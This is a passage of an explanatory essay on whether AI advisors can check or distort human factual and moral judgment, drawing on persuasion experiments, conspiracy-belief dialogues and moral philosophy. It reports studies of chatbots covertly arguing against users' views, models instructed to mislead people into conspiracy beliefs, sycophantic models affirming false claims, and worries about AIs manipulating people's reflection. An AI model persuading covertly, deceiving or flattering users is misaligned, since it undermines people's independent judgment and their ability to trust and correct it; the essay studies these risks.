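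A recent field experiment gives reason to doubt that AI steadily reshapes its users' opinions on every subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote. A single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved another group's opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

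The hidden arguments were rare, as the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations and four in ten participants never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who received an argument was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

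The bakery owner is closer to the people in the open conversation, because she asked for advice and will read the whole answer. Adoption should therefore be strongest on subjects people ask about and weak on those an AI mentions in passing. The experiment's chatbot always argued against what people believed, which leaves an important case untested. An advisor with an inherited error would agree with many of its users and might meet less resistance.

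Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. When instructed to favor social media, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### Advice that corrects people

Advice can also remove errors for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was no higher two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* later issued an expression of concern because the authors had found inconsistencies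 in their data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 participants in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The main results were the same.

The same researchers later repeated the experiment with 2,193 new participants to find out why it works. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in one study and 14.6 in another, compared with 1.4 after a conversation about something else. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Announcing that the AI would try to change people's minds made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies, although the study could have missed moderate effects. The studies measured belief only right after the conversation.

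Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found a similar effect among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A conversation that addressed each person's claims reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong.

Reasons mattered in these experiments, although they made no difference to judgments of the footbridge dilemma. This is probably because people need evidence to give up a factual belief they already hold, while people torn over a dilemma will follow advice in either direction. The difference also affects the check, because someone who changed their mind over evidence can still go back and find a mistake in it.

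False or misleading evidence can still convince people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models instructed to mislead raised people's belief in conspiracy theories, and participants rated the misleading AI more favorably than the truthful one. Later correction could undo the effect, and truthful arguments were more likely than misleading ones to produce very large changes of mind. The truth seems to have some advantage, but not enough to protect people from an advisor that argues well for a mistake.

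### Ways to keep a judgment independent

One common precaution is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe et al., 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo does this when people label sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as the speaker's age. Annotators label the sentences first, and a senior expert later reviews selected cases in which a model's label differs from theirs. The team chose this order because other studies had found that AI suggestions influence people's labels, but it did not measure how much the order helps.

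Recording a judgment before seeing the advice protects it from that advice, but not from what the person has already absorbed from earlier advice. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, participants recorded an answer before seeing the network's every time, and their answers still drifted by more than 10 points. A dated record can at least reveal this drift. If the bakery owner writes down her verdict on each big decision, she can check after a few years whether her verdicts have moved closer to the advisor's, and whether they have also turned out better.

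People can also ask for advice without revealing their own view, since models tend towards sycophancy. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test of seven models in which users kept insisting on false statements, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed these statements in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, so the precaution matters far more with some models than others. It probably matters even more for questions without an obvious answer. Flattering answers may also make people less watchful. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that such answers increase users' trust and dependence.

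But if the owner never gives the advisor her reasons, it can't point out what is wrong with them. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI was always told what participants believed and why. The bakery owner can get both benefits by showing the advisor her reasons only after it has given a verdict, then asking which is the weakest.

Developers can protect the check by keeping some labels that people made without AI. Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat human feedback as if AI had not influenced it. Independent labels would let developers test that assumption. In the face experiment, people who had never seen the network said "more sad" 53 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent of the time for people at the end of a session with it. Comparing about 600 labels from each group would usually reveal a gap of that size.

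The people who supply the reserve must have had little exposure to the advisor, because hiding its answers while they work does not remove what they have already learned from it. Labels from before a model's release meet this condition, but they still contain the errors that people shared before they had AI advisors, so correct answers are better where they are available. Old labels also can't cover new questions, such as how to judge a new kind of loan. For those, developers would need raters who rarely use AI, and such raters may differ from other people in other ways too.

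## Can an AI advisor check moral and philosophical judgment?

The bakery owner's decision is also moral. She promised her assistant a job until he retires, but to keep that promise she would have to take out a loan that puts her family's home at risk. She can eventually check her forecast against sales figures, but she has no similar record for checking whether she owed more to her assistant or to her family. Even a reserve of judgments that people made without AI would only add more opinions on that question.

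### An instrument that nobody can calibrate

Philosophers often test moral principles against intuitions, meaning judgments that seem right before anyone has argued for them. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Robert Cummins (1998) argued that intuitions are useless as evidence because nobody can calibrate them. We can calibrate a telescope before trusting what it shows of the moon by pointing it at a distant mountain, then walking there to see whether the mountain looks the same. We have no independent way to check an intuition about promises, and if we had another way of finding out what people owe each other, we would no longer need the intuition.

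The usual method in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Cummins points out that observation and theory also support each other in science, since a theory helps scientists decide which observations to dismiss as noise. But scientists can check whether the theory's predictions come true. Without such a test, a person could dismiss her sound intuitions, keep the faulty ones and still reach a perfect fit.

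If training makes an AI advisor share human moral and philosophical intuitions, its agreement with them shows only that the training worked. The advisor would agree even if the intuitions were wrong, so its agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

One reply is that Cummins asks too much. We can check sight against touch, but we can't check all our senses without relying on at least one of them, and few people conclude that sight is useless. Irikefe, in *Synthese*, considers the worry that quirks of the human mind have distorted everything philosophers infer from intuitions, and argues that we can resist the conclusion that such reasoning gives us little knowledge.

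Another reply is that consistency checks need no calibration. An intuition that changes when someone rewords the question is suspect whatever the right answer is. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium*, published in *Metaphilosophy*, proposes a similar method, which keeps intuitions as evidence but checks how far biases have influenced them. An advisor could help by asking the bakery owner about her promise in a dozen different ways. The advisor's own answers would need the same testing, because researchers have found omission bias and sensitivity to wording in models. These tests can expose bad intuitions, but an intuition that passes all of them may still be wrong.

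### An advisor that applies a person's own principles

Perhaps an advisor doesn't need moral intuitions of its own. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that works out what a person's own principles require. Someone who cares about the environment may still put a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents go. The software would have this information, and it would not get tired or upset.

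The two philosophers adapt an idea from Roderick Firth, who imagined an ideal observer that knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor gives conditional verdicts of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." People who can't state their principles would answer questions about cases, and the software would infer rules from their answers. Experts would add "moral filters" to stop it from recommending acts such as theft or murder.

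For the bakery owner, much of the benefit would come from facts. If she enters two principles, that she must keep her promises and that she must not gamble with her children's home, the advisor might satisfy both by finding a loan that requires no personal guarantee. It could also remind her that last year she told a friend to put his family first.

Giubilini and Savulescu discuss the bootstrapping problem, which is that people who alter their own moral faculties can judge the result only with those altered faculties. An external advisor is easier to inspect, but Giubilini and Savulescu admit that it doesn't solve the problem, because the user would judge its advice by the same principles that produced it. They place some hope in advice that surprises the user. A user who tells the advisor that her principle is to do as much good as possible may learn that she should give away most of her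 income. She could then give more, adopt a milder principle, or decide that the theory is too demanding. The advisor has shown her that she doesn't accept what her principle implies, but not whether she should change the principle or her behavior.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that people don't have a stable set of principles to enter. Their priorities shift with experience and with how someone describes a situation, and they are never both free of bias and able to report their true values. The bakery owner might put her promise first on a day when her assistant has stayed late, and her family first after dinner with her children. An advisor set up on either day would consistently apply that day's priority.

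Liu and colleagues also argue that accepting moral advice is itself a moral judgment, open to the biases the advisor is meant to correct. They recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he has already partly chosen the answer, because he knows what kind of advice that priest gives. Users of an artificial moral advisor would face the same choice, since Giubilini and Savulescu suggest offering Catholic and utilitarian versions. Users may also accept the advice they like and ignore the rest. If the software learns from their reactions, it will end up sycophantic, telling them what they like to hear.

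Their most general objection is that a person can't tell good moral advice from bad without already knowing what good moral advice is, and someone who knows that hardly needs the advisor. This goes too far, because noticing a consideration is often harder than recognizing its importance. The bakery owner may never have asked what her assistant wants, but see immediately that it matters once the advisor raises it. The objection is much stronger when the advisor gives only a verdict. In the footbridge experiment, people followed ChatGPT's advice whichever choice it recommended, so their acceptance was no evidence that the advice was good.

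### If evolution distorted our values

Human nature might lead nearly everyone to make some of the same errors. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine what this would mean for AI. They borrow an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply similar reasoning to moral beliefs. If natural selection gave people a belief because it helped their ancestors reproduce, they would hold it whether or not it was true.

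Under Goldman's test for a blind follower, a person's belief is no evidence for a claim if they would be equally likely to hold it whether the claim were true or false. An advisor trained to repeat such beliefs adds no evidence for them. For example, if evolution has made people care too little about strangers, an AI aligned with their values will also care too little about strangers.

Dale and Saad do not claim that any debunking argument is sound, and they note that philosophers fiercely dispute these arguments. The broadest arguments target all moral beliefs, which leaves no standard for deciding what to correct. Narrower arguments are more useful to an advisor. One such argument is that people rank other species low because of an old tendency to favor their own group. A person can examine that history, consider whether she has any independent reason for the ranking, and lower her confidence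 if she finds none.

Raters may be poor judges of such arguments. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how an adult without special training would respond to one. They also worry that a clever argument could persuade a powerful AI to abandon sound values. The AI might even debunk its own values, since it would know that people had shaped them in ways that don't track the truth. Dale and Saad therefore want AIs to err on the side of changing their values too little, and to leave people able to correct the AIs' mistakes.

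One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when most or all of its members agree. In a proposed test, three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing. But copies of one model are likely to share many weaknesses, so a bad argument that persuades one may well persuade all three.

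Dale and Saad acknowledge that requiring broad agreement is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When an existing practice is a terrible wrong, a parliament that rarely acts will leave it in place.

### An advisor in a slaveholding society

Suppose a slaveholding society built an AI advisor. Most of its pretraining text was written by people who took slavery for granted, but some consists of abolitionist pamphlets, sermons and memoirs by people who had escaped. The raters are free citizens, and 80 percent of them prefer a reply that defends slavery to one that condemns it. Could the advisor tell a slaveholder that he is doing wrong?

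Before any ratings, suppose the model condemns slavery in one reply out of five, so the odds are 1 to 4. The raters prefer the other reply by 4 to 1, which gives it a lead of about 1.39 points in the reward model. By the textbook formula for training on human feedback,

$$\text{odds of condemning slavery} = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4^{-1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ again sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the model will condemn slavery about once in 4 million replies. Real training would not follow the formula exactly, but a direct question would almost always get the majority's answer.

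The result depends heavily on who rates the replies. In 1860, enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the American slave states. If they supplied a third of the ratings and always preferred the reply that condemned slavery, only 53 percent of all raters would prefer the reply that defended it. With the same $\beta$, the model would condemn slavery in about one in 16 replies. But a society that let enslaved people rate the advisor's moral advice would already have accepted much of the abolitionists' case.

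The model learns abolitionist arguments in pretraining, and the ratings need not erase them. The ratings could teach it not to endorse those arguments while leaving it able to explain them. Raters who despise a view may still reward an accurate account of it, so a slaveholder who asked for the strongest case against slavery might get one.

Training on checkable questions could help the advisor challenge the factual claims that people used to defend slavery. The 1840 US census seemed to show that free Black people in the North were far more likely to be insane than enslaved people in the South, and defenders of slavery cited it. The physician Edward Jarvis found that the census listed insane Black people in northern towns that had no Black residents. An advisor trained to compare tables could have found the same error, even if every rater wanted the figures to be true. Correcting the figures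 would remove one excuse for slavery, but someone who thought that enslaved people's interests didn't count would still see no reason to free them.

The advisor might also apply the raters' own ideas more widely than they do. If they reward fairness in disputes between neighbors, it could learn a general idea of fairness that covers enslaved people. But with enough ratings about slavery, it would learn the raters' exception too, because "be fair, except to slaves" is a short and predictable rule, the kind of systematic error that Yudkowsky expects a capable learner to pick up.

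### What models trained on old text show

Nobody seems to have built this advisor. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models trained only on historical text, but their cutoff years range from 1875 to 1930, all after the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* explains that a current model can't replace them by role-playing, because it can't forget what it has read about later events. Old text does preserve old attitudes, though. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) describes a method for tracing moral feelings about subjects such as slavery over two centuries of writing.

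Models trained on old text also repeat its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on Polish models trained only on text written before 1918. When the researchers gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a population study, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away. A reader could tell from the contradiction that the figures were invented, but correcting them would not have removed the hostile framing. The researchers chose a loaded phrase, so these samples show only that such text is easy to elicit.

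The closest thing to a test of an AI advisor from a past society involves Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had 121 people talk to Talkie's chat version and predict its moral verdicts, while 119 others did the same with GPT-5.5. Users often asked Talkie about women, race and homosexuality. Some noticed that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups, and challenged it. Talkie had therefore learned a principle that could have corrected its judgments about those groups, but people with different views had to apply it.

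The experiment also changed what people thought of the past. On a seven-point scale, Talkie's users lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66, while GPT-5.5's users lowered theirs from 5.54 to 5.39. However, Talkie's users were not significantly more likely than GPT-5.5's to say the conversation had made them reconsider their own values, though one wondered which of today's beliefs future generations will find shocking.

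Talkie is an imperfect stand-in for a past society. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, it mixes ideas from across the 19th and early 20th centuries, and once named Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving text over-represents people who could write and publish. This would matter even more for a slaveholding society, since many American slave states banned teaching enslaved people to read. No one from the period rated Talkie's answers. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its makers trained the chat version on old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, then used an AI judge to improve how it followed instructions.

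*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes comparing a model before and after its later training, which would help show where its moral views come from. It also proposes tests that use invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans". If replacing only the invented names with familiar ones changes a model's judgment of a policy, the model is reacting to the names and not to anyone's circumstances. Researchers could also train a historical model on ratings that follow the majority opinion of its period and see which objections survive.

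Most current tests would count such objections as mistakes. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 tested whether verdicts were consistent, and 10 tested whether they were reasonable even if they differed from the standard. If the slaveholding society had used its own citizens' opinions as the standard, its advisor would have scored best by defending slavery.

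### Trusting AI on open questions because of its record

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, has suggested a way to avoid using moral opinions as the standard. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, describes the plan. Developers would build several highly capable AIs that reason in different ways. For example, one might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. They would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting to find out which ways of reasoning work best, then ask the most successful AIs questions whose answers nobody can check. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says he expects AI to extend expert advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of subjective judgment, including parts of philosophy.

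The plan is an answer to Cummins, because it calibrates a way of reasoning instead of an intuition. A telescope that works on mountains probably works on the moon, even though nobody has checked it there. We already accept some conclusions of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved too far away for us ever to observe again. We believe they still exist because that follows from physics that works wherever we can test it.

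Good reasoning about morality may differ from good reasoning about science. Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection and accepts that it might be right. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, but a simple moral theory may leave out something that matters. Careful reasoning may also make an AI's beliefs more coherent without correcting the assumptions it started from. Suppose two AIs both get 95 percent of their forecasts right. One holds that people should keep promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good, and the other disagrees. Their forecasting records are no evidence of which one is right about promises.

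A good record could still be valuable. Suppose a moral judgment is right only if its facts, reasoning and starting point are all sound. If a person's are sound 80, 80 and 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, she will be right about 45 percent of the time. An advisor with perfect facts and reasoning but her starting points would be right 70 percent of the time. However, its remaining errors would all come from starting points she shares, so she could not catch them.

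Developers could add philosophical questions with seemingly certain answers to the test, but people would supply those answers, and the slaveholding society would have been certain of some terrible ones. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests looking for conclusions that AIs with very different methods agree on, but AIs trained on the same human text might agree only because they share its assumptions.

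Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that AIs will likely at least come closer than people. The second claim is easier to defend, since it would be true if AIs simply had better facts and made fewer reasoning mistakes.

### Philosophy that people would endorse on reflection

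In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay, sets a different goal. He wants AIs to do philosophy in the way that people would endorse on reflection. He argues that AIs will have to apply human concepts in situations that people have never faced and may not understand, and that there may be no objectively correct way to do this. The way people would endorse may depend on peculiarities of human psychology that we can't describe well ourselves.

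One of Carlsmith's examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice can be extended to this question in more than one way, and people may care which way an AI chooses even if none is uniquely correct. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs will eventually be able to do human-like philosophy. He is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it, partly because philosophy is so hard to evaluate. Forecasters later find out whether they were right, but philosophers never get that kind of feedback on ethical questions. They can learn that opinion has changed, but the change alone doesn't show whether it has improved.

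Carlsmith's standard requires more of an advisor than agreement with its raters. Some of the free citizens in the slaveholding society might have changed their minds if they had read the escaped people's memoirs, heard their neighbors' excuses refuted and had time to think. An advisor that aimed for the views they would reach on reflection could object to their present ones. But others might have reflected for years and become better at defending slavery. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may differ in how they would reflect as well as in what they now value, and he leaves open whose reflection should count.

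An AI could also influence the reflection people use to judge it. Carlsmith considers manipulation one of the most serious cases, because an AI may foresee that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the AI explains it. Asking the person which explanation is fair would raise the same problem. This is a more specific version of Wei Dai's worry that people's values are not safe from the AIs that try to serve them.

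In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. The company also wants Claude to behave conventionally by default, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This caution suits an advisor, which can disagree without acting on its disagreement. In a slaveholding society, however, it could lead an advisor to distrust its own objection to slavery, unless the advisor gave more weight to values that slaveholders also professed, such as the wrongness of cruelty and theft.

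### Checking everything except the starting points

An advisor can examine most parts of a moral judgment in ways that a person can confirm:

| What the advisor examines | In the bakery | In the slaveholding society | How a person can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | The assistant could not find another job | Freedom drives people insane | Look for evidence |
| Inconsistent verdicts | She told a friend to put his family first | Equality is a right, but not for everyone | Compare the verdicts |
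| Effects of wording | "Breaking a promise" or "letting him go with six months' pay" | "Property" or "people" | Answer both versions |
| Neglected arguments | He might prefer a pension contribution now | Memoirs by people who escaped | Read them and consider whether they matter |
| Starting points | How much a promise weighs against a home | Whether everyone's interests count | No agreed method |

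The first four can change a great deal. If the bakery owner learns that a rival would hire her assistant, she may no longer have to choose between him and her family. Neglected arguments are the least certain of the four, because she has to judge their importance by the values she already has. There is also little research on how well models find them. According to Snoswell and colleagues, almost all the studies they surveyed gave models scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details.

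Conflicting moral starting points can both pass all these checks. Neuman discusses the idea of choosing rules for a society without knowing who you will be in it. Suppose that under one policy, nine people in ten have a welfare of 10 and the tenth has 1, while under another everyone has 6. The economist John Harsanyi reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being each person should choose the highest average, which favors the first policy (9.1 compared with 6). The philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst off, which favors the second. Both approaches are impartial, and people who know all the facts can apply either one consistently. An advisor can explain exactly how the approaches differ, but it can't settle the disagreement by finding an error in one of them.

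Whether an advisor could succeed at this last step depends on what morality is. Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On their view, an advisor succeeds if its verdicts come closer to the truth, so one that condemned slavery would have succeeded even if nobody in its society ever agreed. But to answer Cummins, realists still have to explain how we could tell such an advisor from one that was confidently wrong.

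Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Constructivists, for example, think that moral truth is whatever people would settle on if they started from their own values and reflected well with full information. On this view, people can be wrong even about values they now hold firmly, and an advisor succeeds by helping them reach the conclusions they would settle on. Researchers can at least partly test this by giving people the facts and time to think, then seeing whether they come to accept the advice and still accept it later. Dale and Saad note that constructivism doesn't entirely escape the debunking arguments, because learning how evolution shaped a value might lead people to give it up on reflection.

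Realists and constructivists differ most over a slaveholder who knows all the facts, has read the memoirs, reasons consistently and still defends slavery. A realist can say that he is wrong, but can't explain how an advisor trained by people like him would have found out. A constructivist has to either show that he reflected badly after all or accept that, by the slaveholder's own standards, the advisor had nothing left to correct. The two views differ less sharply over the bakery owner. If she and her advisor have checked everything else and still disagree about how much her promise should count, a realist will want to know which of them is right, while a constructivist will want to know which view she would keep.
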